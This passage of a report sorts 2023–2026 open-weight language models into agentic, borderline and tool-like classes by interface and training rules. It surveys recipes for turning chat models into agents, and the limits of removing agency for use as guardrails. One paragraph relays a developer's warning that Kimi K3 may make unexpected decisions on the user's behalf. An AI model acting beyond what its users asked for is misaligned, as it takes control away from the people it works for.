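| CharXiv, scientific charts | 91.3 | 84.8 | 6.5 |
| MathVision, mathematics with figures | 97.8 | 94.3 | 3.5 |
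| MMMU-Pro, university questions with images | 83.4 | 81.6 | 1.8 |

K3 scored higher with tools on every benchmark compared, and it gained most where it had the most room to improve. Moonshot reports similar gains for the closed model GPT-5.6 Sol, of 13.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 18 on ZeroBench. Qwen3-235B lost five points with tools on software repair in 2025, although that was a different kind of test and the model ran without long reasoning.

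Moonshot also warns that K3's output can become "highly unstable" if a scaffold drops the model's past reasoning from the context, because K3 was trained with that reasoning always kept. The same can happen if a scaffold switches to K3 halfway through another model's session. GLM-5 has a similar mode for coding agents. Scaffolds for these models have to do more than use the correct tool-call format, and the interface rule doesn't cover those other requirements.

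### Beam and the browsing it didn't practise

Reflection AI announced Beam on 5 October 2026, and Turing Post dates the release of the weights to 16 October. Beam is a text-only model with 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token.

Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026) describes Beam's training, based on Reflection's announcement. Reinforcement learning ran for four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs. It used about a million environments in coding, agent work, science and other fields, and produced more than 100 million attempts, or about 100 per environment. Reflection also used 1.3 billion sandboxes for training and grading, or about 13 per attempt.

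Beam therefore meets the training rule. It also meets the interface rule, because this kind of training needs a format for the model's actions. Reflection also trained a separate safety model from the same starting checkpoint and then combined the two by distillation. As with GLM-4.5, this does not change the result, because both models were trained as steps towards one release. Beam counts as agentic.

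According to Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests*, Beam's browsing scores rose during a training phase that included no browsing tasks. When Beam had web access, it also began to look for other language models and send them questions, and to use online services that read text from scanned documents.

There are at least three ways to explain the rise in browsing scores.

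- Skills may have transferred. Coding in a sandbox rewards a model for trying something, reading the result and changing course, and a web browser is another environment that responds.
- Beam may simply have become more capable. Song and colleagues could predict scores on agentic tests from ordinary tests of reasoning and instruction following, so anything that improves those skills may improve browsing as well.
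- Beam may have met browsing earlier. The claim covers one phase, and the earlier phases or the supervised examples may have included web searches that this phase merely sharpened.

Giving the same computing power to single-answer problems instead of sandbox tasks would help Reflection separate these explanations. If browsing scores rose just as much, general capability would be the better explanation. If they rose only with sandbox tasks, that would favour transfer. To rule out the third explanation, Reflection would have to list the tasks in every phase.

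Beam's class is the same under any of these explanations, because the training rule depends on whether a model had any agentic reinforcement learning, not on which tasks it covered. A rule that sorted models skill by skill would do worse. For example, someone who inferred from the task list for Beam's agentic training that it wouldn't improve at browsing would have been wrong. The list shows what the developer rewarded, but it doesn't limit what the model will do with a new tool.

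Beam was already training as an agent, so it doesn't show whether agent skills could also appear in a tool-like model after training that involved no environment. Evidence from earlier models suggests such skills would not appear. Llama 2-Chat could use a calculator without training but failed at nearly all the long tasks in AgentBench, and Yu and colleagues' small reasoning model stopped calling its code interpreter. For anyone who wants a non-agentic guardrail, though, the tool-like label describes what the developer did but doesn't guarantee what the model can do. Beam makes the gap between the two look wider.

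Beam was not the best open agent, despite its heavy agentic training. It scored 44.4 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 74.2. FutureSearch puts Beam tenth among open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines scores from many tests. Beam also trailed Kimi K3 on BrowseComp, a browsing test. LLM Reference lists a preview score of 77.4 for Beam, and Moonshot reports 91.2 for K3, though each company ran its own tests.

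### Small models and unfinished ones

Small models seem the most likely to still be tool-like, because they run on phones and laptops and their mistakes do more harm in long tasks. The best evidence on them comes from K2-Horizon, a set of six models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. K2-Horizon is unrelated to Kimi K2.

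*K2-Horizon* (2026) introduces all six of its models as "designed for agentic tasks". The largest, with 375 billion parameters, clearly fits that description. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five expert versions of it, for search, office-style knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. Each expert acted in an environment such as a sandbox, a search engine or a simulated user, and a program or judge scored the outcome. The team then merged the experts' weights and used supervised fine-tuning to fix the merged model's weaknesses, which included handling unfamiliar scaffolds.

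The models with 3.7 and 7 billion parameters went through much the same process. The team found that extensive training on long tasks made small models prone to repeating themselves in loops, so it added a short final stage that trained the models against their own looping outputs. These two models are provisionally agentic.

The team used a different recipe for the 0.9-billion-parameter model, which is meant for phones. It alternated reinforcement learning between mathematics and code, because training on mathematics alone made the model's outputs too uniform. It then trained experts in instruction following and in science, and combined them. The team's outline of this recipe includes no tasks in which the model acts over several turns and an environment replies, so the model fails the training rule. It probably passes the interface rule, because the team's general recipe for all six models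 includes agent trajectories before post-training. That makes it borderline, and no finished general-purpose model in the table below is closer to tool-like.

The two middle sizes, 32 and 36 billion parameters, are harder to classify. The team writes that these models follow an adapted version of the flagship's pipeline, but its timeline for them shows only pre-training, mid-training and supervised fine-tuning.

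A small model isn't necessarily tool-like. In April, Ai2 (2026), the institute that made Olmo 3, introduced MolmoWeb, which has versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters and only carries out tasks on web pages. Given a screenshot of a page, it chooses the next step, and it repeats this until the task is complete. Whether it is agentic or borderline under the rules depends on whether Ai2 trained it with rewards or demonstrations.

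Unfinished models are the other source of tool-like releases. The K2 Team published 380 checkpoints from every stage of training, and those from pre-training are tool-like. If each checkpoint counts as a release, this one family adds more than ten times as many releases as the tables for 2023 to 2025 contain, and the tool-like class is growing quickly. But that count means very little, because hardly anyone will run most of the checkpoints.

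Base checkpoints are also changing. GLM-5, like GLM-4.5, was trained on synthetic agent trajectories during mid-training, and the GLM-5 Team counts that stage as part of the base model. The K2 Team also writes the trajectories in the same chat template that the finished models use. A checkpoint from the end of that stage has learned a tool-call format before any post-training, so it passes the interface rule and is borderline. The label "tool-like" is safe only for checkpoints from before mid-training, and a downloader can't tell whether a file called "base" comes from before or after that stage without reading the developer's report.

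### The classes

Sizes are in billions of parameters, first the total and then the number active for each token where the two differ.

| Release | Date | Size | Tool-call format | Agentic reinforcement learning | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Early 2026 | 744 / 40 | Yes | Yes | Agentic |
| GLM-5.2 | By July 2026 | 744 / 40 | Implied by GLM-5 | Implied by GLM-5 | Agentic, provisional |
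| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Unconfirmed | Implied by K2 | Implied | Agentic, provisional |
| Kimi K2.6 | By August 2026 | Unconfirmed | Implied by K2 | Implied by K2 | Agentic, provisional |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2,800 / 104 | Yes | Yes | Agentic |
| Beam | October 2026 | 501 / 23 | Implied by its training | Yes | Agentic |
| K2-Horizon, largest | November 2026 | 375 / 23 | Yes | Yes, through merged experts | Agentic |
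| K2-Horizon, 7 and 3.7 | November 2026 | 7 and 3.7 | Yes | Yes, similar to the largest | Agentic, provisional |
| K2-Horizon, 32 and 36 | November 2026 | 32 and 36 / 4 | Yes | Unclear | Borderline or agentic |
| K2-Horizon, smallest | November 2026 | 0.9 | Implied | None described | Borderline, provisional |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | February 2026 | 397 / 17 | Training implied | Unconfirmed | Borderline or agentic |
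| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 550 / 55 | Training implied | Unconfirmed | Borderline or agentic |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 2026 | 30 / 3 | Training implied | Unconfirmed | Borderline or agentic |
| Trinity-Large-Thinking | 2026 | 400 / 13 | Training implied | Unconfirmed | Borderline or agentic |
| MolmoWeb | April 2026 | 4 and 8 | Implied by its purpose | Unconfirmed | Borderline or agentic |

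DeepSeek V4 and V4.1 Flash, Laguna S 2.1, Mistral Large 4, and Meta's Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open remain unsorted. So does Ornith-1.5-122B, a newer model whose developer reports a BrowseComp score of 78.5. Classifying these models would require checking each developer's account of the training. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is very likely agentic, since it scored 90.6 on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.1, ahead of Kimi K3's 88.3, and its 2025 predecessor V3.2 had a large agentic training programme.

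The table covers general-purpose models, plus MolmoWeb as a contrast, so it doesn't show how many translation models, classifiers and models for a single profession came out in 2026. Those are natural candidates for the tool-like class, because a model doesn't need to call tools to translate a sentence, for example.

### How much of "built for agents" is marketing?

NVIDIA (2026), which hosts Qwen3.5 for developers, lists its intended uses as chat, document retrieval, image understanding, tool calling and agentic workflows. The model card for Nvidia's own Nemotron 3 Ultra, reproduced by the hosting company FriendliAI, recommends it for agentic workflows, reasoning, long documents and multilingual work. These lists cover almost everything a language model can do. Interfaze's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B A3B BF16*, a comparison page by a rival vendor, includes tool calling as one supported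 feature in a table.

NVIDIA promotes the American company Arcee's Trinity models by citing the number of tokens people have run through them, including 55.2 billion that Trinity-Large-Thinking generated in the coding scaffold Kilo Code in under three weeks. This shows that people use the model as an agent, but not how Arcee trained it. Token counts are also high for any model used this way, because a scaffold sends the whole history back at every turn. An earlier preview version served 3.37 trillion tokens in two months, which would amount to about 3.6 million tasks if all of them had gone on 30-turn tasks of 930,000 tokens each.

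Where developers describe the training, it mostly supports their claim that the models are agentic. Zhipu, Moonshot and Reflection each describe large numbers of environments and the engineering needed to run them. The exception is K2-Horizon's smallest model, which its developers call agentic but describe as trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, instructions and science.

The most persuasive evidence about Kimi K3 is in Moonshot's list of its faults, since a company has little reason to invent them. Moonshot writes that because the training put special emphasis on long, difficult tasks, K3 may make "unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" when a request is ambiguous or something small goes wrong. Moonshot advises anyone who needs K3 to stay within fixed limits to write those limits into the system prompt or an instruction file that the scaffold reads.

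## Can a tool-like model be made into an agent after release?

A tool-like model can often be made into an agent after release, but this usually takes further training. A scaffold alone can get some chat models through short tasks that resemble the examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on one or two thousand trajectories has enabled models that failed almost every task of a given kind to succeed at most of them. Making an agentic model tool-like is harder, because removing its tools leaves its weights unchanged.

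Strictly speaking, a model's class doesn't change after release, because it applies to one dated set of weights and a fine-tuned copy counts as a new release. The important question is how well the class predicts what other people will make from those weights.

### What a prompt can do alone

*ReAct* (2022) is the standard way to get a language model to act without training it. The prompt contains a complete worked example of a similar task, in which short thoughts alternate with actions and their results, followed by the new task. The model continues the pattern, and whenever it writes an action, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model doesn't need a tool-call format because all of this is ordinary text.

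The method can work well. *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024) reports that the original experiments used 134 household chores in ALFWorld, the text simulation that AgentBench later drew on. Google's PaLM-540B completed 70.9% of them and a version of GPT-3 completed 78.4%. Both models are older than any release classified in this report.

A worked example helped Llama 2-Chat far less. When Zeng, Liu and colleagues gave one to the 70-billion-parameter version in *AgentTuning* (2023), it completed 3 of 50 ALFWorld tasks.

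*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) suggests why the method is so uneven. It attributes the gains to how closely the worked example resembles the new task, rather than to the alternation of thoughts with actions or the content of the thoughts. Small changes to the example, such as replacing words with synonyms, disturbed the results. If these findings hold, ReAct prompting mostly gives a model an example to copy. That may be enough for a company that repeats the same task many times, but a general-purpose agent will often face tasks for which nobody has written an example.

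The choice of model matters a lot even when the prompt is the same. *Towards Autonomous Agents* also ran ReAct prompts on small open-weight models, and Google's gemma-2-9b-it did best. The paper gives the model's success rate as 62% in a 12-hour run and as 40% elsewhere, so the figure is uncertain. Gemma-2-9b-it beat models including the base checkpoints of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 2 7B, as well as Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which has a tool-call format.

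There were signs as early as 2022 that training would do more than prompting. *FireAct* (2023), a later project on fine-tuning agents, cites a small experiment in the ReAct paper in which a fine-tuned PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat a prompted PaLM with 540 billion on questions that need facts from several Wikipedia pages. According to the ReAct paper's notes, models fine-tuned to answer directly soon got worse with more training, while those fine-tuned to act generally kept improving.

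### Llama 2 three months later

Zeng and colleagues published the first well-documented conversion of a tool-like model into an agent in October 2023, three months after Meta released Llama 2. GPT-4 attempted tasks in six environments, including ALFWorld, a mock shop, databases and a Linux command line, and GPT-3.5 did some of the web-browsing tasks. The team started with about 35,000 task instructions and kept 1,866 trajectories, nearly all of which fully succeeded.

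They then fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on a mixture of these trajectories and ordinary conversations between people and OpenAI's models. Training maximised

J(θ) = η E_agent[ log π(y|x) ] + (1 − η) E_chat[ log π(y|x) ],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to the text x, and the two averages run over the trajectories and the conversations. The weight η sets the share of agent data. Zeng and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1 on the smallest model and settled on 0.2, so ordinary conversation made up most of the training.

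The new models, called AgentLM, did much better on the tasks they had practised. In ALFWorld the 70-billion-parameter model's score rose from 6% to 86%, above GPT-4's 78%, and the 7-billion-parameter model's rose from 2% to 84%. The larger model's score in the mock shop rose from 1.5 to 64.9. Scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding hardly changed.

Doing well in an environment after training on it is weak evidence of general agency, so Zeng and colleagues also tested six kinds of task that weren't in the training data. The scores below are averages on a scale where 1 is typical of the models tested. GPT-3.5 scored 1.49.

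| Size | Llama 2-Chat | Fine-tuned on chat only | On trajectories only | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| 13B | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| 70B | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 1.40 |

Adding trajectories to chat data gave the two smaller models no measurable gain on unfamiliar tasks, and training on trajectories alone made them worse than the originals. Only the largest model applied what it had learned to new kinds of task. Vicuna 13B's lead over Llama 2-Chat 13B on AgentBench is consistent with these results.

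Zeng and colleagues suspect that Llama 2-Chat already had agent abilities and that fine-tuning activated them. Their main evidence is that the fine-tuned models made far fewer elementary mistakes, such as choosing invalid actions or repeating themselves. Their suspicion may well be right for simple tasks on unfamiliar web pages, where the largest model went from 0.7% to 60.7%. On WebArena, which uses realistic websites, it went from 0.6% to only 3.8%, so it apparently had little hidden ability for harder web tasks.

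AgentLM learned a fixed format for writing thoughts and actions, so it meets the interface rule. Its developers used no reinforcement learning, so it fails the training rule and is borderline. The original Llama 2-Chat is still classed as tool-like.

*AgentBank* (2024) scaled the method up to more than 50,000 trajectories. It argued that earlier projects had covered too few tasks to show whether open models could learn general agent skills.

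### The 2026 recipes

The largest open study of this kind is *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 100,000 trajectories made in four steps.

1. They tested 95 sources of tasks and kept four: two sets of synthetic software repairs, and two sets of questions people had asked online, one about computer use and one about a cryptocurrency.
2. To get more variety, they had a language model rewrite the cryptocurrency questions, turning fewer than a thousand originals into more than 21,000 versions.
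3. GLM-4.7, a successor to GLM-4.5, attempted the tasks at a command line in isolated sandboxes.
4. They dropped every trajectory with fewer than five turns.

Qwen3-32B's average score on seven agent benchmarks rose from 22.8% to 44.8%. Its score rose from 29.1% to 54.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 7.5% to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The largest gain, from 6.8% to 47.8%, was on a set of medical tasks that the researchers hadn't looked at while designing the data. The model was already agentic, so its class didn't change, but Alibaba's agent training had left a lot of room for improvement.

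GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of the candidate teachers, but the students that learned from it did worst. The best teacher was GLM-4.7, an older and weaker model. Raoof and colleagues don't establish why.

Qwen3-8B, which is borderline at release, was also fine-tuned and then trained further with agentic reinforcement learning. Each fine-tuning run on 10,000 trajectories took 160 GPU-hours. The main reinforcement learning run used short programming puzzles with automatic tests and took about 46 hours on 24 GPUs, or roughly 1,100 GPU-hours. The average score rose from 10.2% to 27.9%, about the same as a version fine-tuned on 100,000 trajectories without reinforcement learning (27.4%). The resulting model passes both rules, so around 1,300 GPU-hours turned a borderline release into an agentic one, not counting data generation or the many trial runs.

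Lyu and colleagues made the same change to Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on eight GPUs. They used about 4,000 mathematics and search problems in addition to their simulated tasks, and skipped fine-tuning because Qwen3 already followed the tool-call format. Qwen3-14B's average score on seven sets of long tool-use tasks rose from 30.6% to 46.3%, and Qwen3-8B's score on the telephone company tasks in TAU-2 rose from 8.8% to 38.2%.

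Part of that gain had little to do with the simulated tools. When Lyu and colleagues trained the smaller model on only the mathematics and search problems, its score on multi-turn function calling rose from 28.1% to 37.9%, compared with 42.6% for the full recipe. The simulated tasks helped more in customer service, but most of that benefit disappeared when the simulated user no longer held back information.

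*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) starts with three small Qwen2.5 models from 2024, provisionally classed as borderline. It tests them on TravelPlanner, where the model has to look up flights, hotels and restaurants and produce an itinerary that meets every constraint. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 1,198 successful trajectories from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, averaging 9.2 tool calls each, and then applied reinforcement learning on about 1,000 further tasks. The table gives success rates, with the best of four reward designs in the last column.

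| Qwen2.5 model | As released (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.0 | 6.9 | 34.9 |
| 3B | 0.0 | 12.2 | 49.9 |
| 7B | 0.1 | 19.7 | 62.8 |

Kimi K2.5, a far larger agentic model, scores below 15% on the same benchmark. The small models are better at planning travel but much worse at nearly everything else. Fine-tuning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average on question answering with a search engine from 18.1% to 41.9%, but the reward design that produced its 62.8% lowered that average to 36.7%. The model had learned some general skills for using tools, and further training on travel planning reduced them.

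Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *KLong*, trained a base model with 106 billion parameters to reproduce machine learning papers, a task that can take 12 hours. General fine-tuning on knowledge, code, mathematics and search brought it to 38.6 on PaperBench. Training on thousands of trajectories from Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the score to 55.9, and the average run grew from 115 turns to 733. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 62.6. The infrastructure could run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once, so this method is too expensive for most people who download a model.

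In 2023 Zeng and colleagues depended on GPT-4 as a teacher, and its owner could cut off access. Most of the teachers in 2026 were open-weight models, including GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Each good open-weight agentic model makes it easier to turn older tool-like models into agents, and nobody can withdraw that model after its release.

### How much depends on the starting model?

Larger models finished well ahead of smaller ones in Wu and colleagues' study. With the same 100,000 trajectories, Qwen3-32B reached 44.8% and Qwen3-8B reached 27.4%.

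Whether a model can already do some of the work also matters, especially for reinforcement learning. When Raoof and colleagues used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning it first, they raised its average on three coding and command-line tests only from 2.7% to 3.6%. When they fine-tuned it first, reinforcement learning raised the average from 15.1% to 21.7%.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose training samples 16 attempts at each task and rewards only complete success. A model with a 5% chance of success fails all 16 about 44% of the time, which leaves nothing to reinforce. A model with a 24% chance, roughly the success rate on software repair after fine-tuning, fails all 16 about 1% of the time. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the share of tasks that give a weak model no signal is probably much larger than this estimate.

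Lyu and colleagues could skip fine-tuning partly because their reward gave credit for each subgoal and their tasks used the function-calling format that Qwen3 already supported. Reasoning models, however, tend not to use tools unless they are first fine-tuned to do so.

*daVinci-Agency* (2026), which gave the same 239 trajectories to four models, is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. The trajectories average 85,000 tokens and 116 tool calls, and follow chains of linked changes to real software projects. The scores are averages over six tests.

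| Starting model | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest Qwen3 model tested | 16.4 | 16.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.0 | 29.2 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 29.5 | 30.7 | 1.2 |
| GLM-4.6 | 44.1 | 47.5 | 3.4 |

GLM-4.6, the strongest model, gained the most. This could mean strong agents learn more from the same examples, but GLM-4.6 also generated the trajectories, so they may have suited it best. The gains for the Qwen models are small enough to be noise.

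None of these studies applied the same training to an old release and a new one. Zeng and colleagues used only Llama 2, and the 2026 projects started from Qwen2.5 or later models. Raoof and colleagues list as a limitation that all their fine-tuning began from the Qwen3 family, so they can't separate the effect of its pre-training from that of their data. The ReAct comparison in *Towards Autonomous Agents* includes old and newer models, but it involves no training, and its Llama 2 entry is a base checkpoint.

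Giving Llama 2 the modern treatment would also be difficult because it can read only about 4,000 tokens at once. Wu and colleagues' trajectories average 10,300 tokens, and those in *daVinci-Agency* are about 20 times Llama 2's limit. A researcher would have to extend its context or cut the trajectories into pieces, as the KLong team did for a much larger model. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which can read 32,000 tokens, would therefore be a better candidate for long tasks than Llama 2-Chat 70B, despite having a tenth of the parameters.

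### Taking the tools away

Someone who wants a tool-like model might start from an agentic one and remove the tool section from its chat template. This only changes a text file. The weights still hold everything the model learned from acting, and anyone can put the section back. Users can also leave the template alone and describe the actions in ordinary text, as in ReAct prompting. The model might do worse in an unfamiliar format, but this is only an inconvenience.

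Forbidding tools in the scaffold is more effective. Kimi K2 was used in a tool-like way in Moonshot's single-answer tests. A company that runs the model on its own servers can rely on this restriction as far as it trusts its own software. It could also prevent the model from ever producing the special markers that open a tool call. All of these measures apply to one deployment, and anyone else who downloads the weights starts without them.

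Switching off a model's tools doesn't address what worries Bengio and colleagues, because any preferences the model got from training are in its weights and could still affect its answers. A safety guardrail built from Kimi K2 with its tools switched off would be a tool-like system with an agentic model inside.

Further training might do more, since it can damage an agent's skills. *daVinci-Agency* fine-tuned GLM-4.6 on about 60,000 trajectories from an outside dataset of coding questions, and the model's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 60.8% to 18.4%. Its score on airline customer service fell only from 62.0% to 56.0%. The project was not trying to remove agency, and a deliberate attempt might work better, but later fine-tuning could undo it. The 2026 recipes suggest that restoring the skills would take a few thousand trajectories at most for a model that had them before, though none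 of the studies tested this.

The training rule would still class a fine-tuned copy as agentic even if later training had erased every effect of agentic reinforcement learning, because the copy inherits the original model's documented training history. For such a model, the gain from tools would be better evidence than the class of whether it is still agentic.

### Which classes last?

The agentic class is the most stable. Changing the template or scaffold does not affect it, and the only known ways to weaken the underlying skills are to retrain the model or neglect the scaffold it needs.

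The borderline class is the least stable. Lyu and colleagues used only eight GPUs to give two Qwen3 models the reward-based training they lacked. A borderline label describes the weights at release and is a poor guide to the versions in use a year later.

Whether a tool-like model can be made into an agent after release depends partly on its size and context length. A small model with a short context, such as Llama 2-Chat 7B, can learn to act in a few environments but will probably never be a good general agent. Larger models have more potential. DeepSeek made its V3 line agentic, and outsiders with enough computing power could attempt the same with R1. Base checkpoints are the most open to this change, because every agentic model started as one.

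The tool-like label is still useful to someone who needs non-agentic weights and controls their own copy. If a hospital runs R1 on its own servers, that copy stays tool-like until somebody there retrains it. Other copies of R1 may not stay tool-like, because their owners can train them as they like.

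## Where do the rules disagree, and how much of the stock lies there?

The interface rule and the training rule disagree about nine of the 43 entries sorted so far. All nine pass the interface rule and fail the training rule. On the best available list of popular open models, such borderline releases account for about two thirds of the downloads that can be sorted.

### Every sorted release

An entry is one release, or several sizes that get the same result. A question mark means the result depends on indirect evidence or on the developer's silence.

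| Release | Date | Interface rule | Training rule | Class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | July 2023 | Fail | Fail | Tool-like | Firm |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, first version | 2023 | Fail | Fail | Tool-like | Fairly firm |
| Mixtral 8x7B | By January 2024 | Fail? | Fail? | Tool-like | Provisional |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Before May 2024 | Fail? | Fail? | Tool-like | Provisional |
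| Mixtral 8x22B | April 2024 | Unclear | Fail? | Tool-like or borderline | Open |
| Llama 3 Instruct | April 2024 | Fail | Fail | Tool-like | Firm |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | By May 2024 | Pass? | Fail? | Borderline | Provisional |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | July 2024 | Pass | Fail | Borderline | Firm |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | September 2024 | Pass? | Fail | Borderline | Provisional |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Fail? | Fail | Tool-like | Provisional |
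| Llama 3.3 Instruct | December 2024 | Pass | Fail? | Borderline | Provisional |
| DeepSeek R1 and R1-Zero | January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Tool-like | Firm |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 2025 | Unclear | Fail? | Tool-like or borderline | Open |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Pass | Fail? | Borderline | Provisional |
| Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | Pass | Pass | Agentic | Firm |
| Six smaller Qwen3 models | April 2025 | Pass | Fail | Borderline | Firm |
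| Kimi-K2-Instruct | July 2025 | Pass | Pass | Agentic | Firm |
| Qwen3-235B, 2507 versions | July 2025 | Pass | Pass? | Agentic | Provisional |
| Smaller Qwen3 models marked 2507 | From July 2025 | Pass | Fail? | Borderline | Provisional |
| Qwen3-Coder | July 2025 | Pass | Pass | Agentic | Firm |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | Pass | Pass | Agentic | Firm |
| GLM-4.5-Air | July 2025 | Pass | Pass? | Agentic | Provisional |
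| gpt-oss, both sizes | August 2025 | Pass | Pass? | Agentic | Provisional |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | September 2025 | Pass? | Fail? | Borderline | Provisional |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | By September 2025 | Pass? | Pass? | Agentic | Provisional |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | Pass | Pass | Agentic | Firm |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Pass | Pass | Agentic | Firm |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | December 2025 | Fail? | Fail? | Tool-like | Provisional |
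| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Pass? | Pass? | Agentic | Provisional |
| GLM-5 | Early 2026 | Pass | Pass | Agentic | Firm |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | February 2026 | Pass? | Unclear | Borderline or agentic | Open |
| MolmoWeb | April 2026 | Pass? | Unclear | Borderline or agentic | Open |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | Pass? | Unclear | Borderline or agentic | Open |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Pass | Pass | Agentic | Firm |
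| GLM-5.2 | By July 2026 | Pass? | Pass? | Agentic | Provisional |
| Kimi K2.6 | By August 2026 | Pass? | Pass? | Agentic | Provisional |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 2026 | Pass? | Unclear | Borderline or agentic | Open |
| Trinity-Large-Thinking | 2026 | Pass? | Unclear | Borderline or agentic | Open |
| Beam | October 2026 | Pass? | Pass | Agentic | Firm |
| K2-Horizon, 375 billion parameters | November 2026 | Pass | Pass | Agentic | Firm |
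| K2-Horizon, 3.7 and 7 billion | November 2026 | Pass | Pass? | Agentic | Provisional |
| K2-Horizon, 32 and 36 billion | November 2026 | Pass | Unclear | Borderline or agentic | Open |
| K2-Horizon, 0.9 billion | November 2026 | Pass? | Fail | Borderline | Provisional |

The table leaves out base checkpoints, unsorted releases such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek V4, and some updates, including Kimi K2 Thinking from November 2025. According to Understanding AI, that model can make several hundred tool calls in a row.

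### One rule instead of two

With a single rule the borderline class disappears, and each release either passes and is agentic or fails and is tool-like.

| Class | Both rules | Interface rule only | Training rule only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 18 | 33 | 18 |
| Borderline | 9 | – | – |
| Tool-like | 8 | 8 | 19 |
| Undecided | 8 | 2 | 6 |

Nine entries are agentic under the interface rule but tool-like under the training rule. They are Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, Llama 3.1 Instruct, Llama 3.3 Instruct, Llama 4, Qwen2.5 Instruct, the six smaller Qwen3 models, the smaller Qwen3 models marked 2507, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B and the smallest K2-Horizon.

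Applying only one rule also settles some open cases. Under the interface rule, Qwen3.5, MolmoWeb, both Nemotron models, Trinity-Large-Thinking and the two middle sizes of K2-Horizon count as agentic, and only Mixtral 8x22B and DeepSeek-V3-0324 stay undecided. Under the training rule, those two count as tool-like and the others stay undecided.

Every release that passes the training rule also passes the interface rule, so the agentic class is the set of releases that pass the training rule. The interface rule only divides the remaining releases into those with a trained tool-call format and those without one.

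### What each mistake costs

The interface rule is easy to check. *RTPO* (2026), a paper on training agents, reproduces Qwen3's chat template, in which the model writes its reasoning, a short comment, and then a tool call between two markers. But all eight Qwen3 sizes from April 2025 share that template, so the rule puts Kimi K3 in the same class as a 0.6-billion-parameter model that can fill in a weather request.

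If regulators adopted this rule, restrictions meant for agents would also cover a K2-Horizon model built for phones. Anyone who wants a non-agentic model as a safety guardrail would have few choices. The only finished models in the table released since May 2024 that the rule classes as non-agentic come from DeepSeek.

The training rule leads to the opposite mistake. Four of the nine entries fail it because the developer describes a recipe without agentic reinforcement learning, and the other five fail because the developer doesn't say whether it used any. Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B is one of those five, although *Same Payload, Different Channel* classes it as built for agents. Under the training rule alone, it would be listed as tool-like alongside Llama 2-Chat, and someone could build a guardrail from a model trained for months to complete tasks. A developer could also keep its models out of the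 agentic class by publishing less about their training.

The choice of rule matters partly because agentic reinforcement learning can improve a model that already has a trained tool-call format, as a test in *DeepSeek-V3.2* shows. DeepSeek took its checkpoint from after supervised fine-tuning, which would probably be a borderline case if released, and trained it further with reinforcement learning on synthetic agent tasks alone, with thinking off. The resulting model beat the starting checkpoint on the tool-use tests TAU-2, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe. DeepSeek ran the test on its own model, but the comparison is unusually clean because both versions share the same pre-training and fine-tuning.

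Each rule is reliable in one direction. Models that pass the training rule have almost certainly practised taking actions, so they are the place to start for someone who wants an agent. Someone who wants to avoid agents should look among models that clearly fail the interface rule, because these have never been taught to call a tool.

### Base checkpoints that have seen agents at work

The sorting treats a base checkpoint as tool-like because it comes before all post-training. GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 undermine that reasoning because their developers added synthetic agent trajectories in mid-training, before any fine-tuning as an assistant. For GLM-5, this stage extended the context window from about 4,000 tokens to 200,000 and concentrated on long agentic data.

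The best argument for calling such a checkpoint tool-like is that it still can't do much with tools. After mid-training, the GLM-4.5 Team gave its expert models a "cold start" of supervised fine-tuning to teach them basic chat, reasoning and tool use, which they would not have needed if they already had those abilities. Agent data is also a small part of the training data. *GLM-5* reports 27 trillion tokens of pre-training data out of 28.5 trillion in total for the base model, which leaves roughly 5% for the later stages, and only some of that consists of trajectories.

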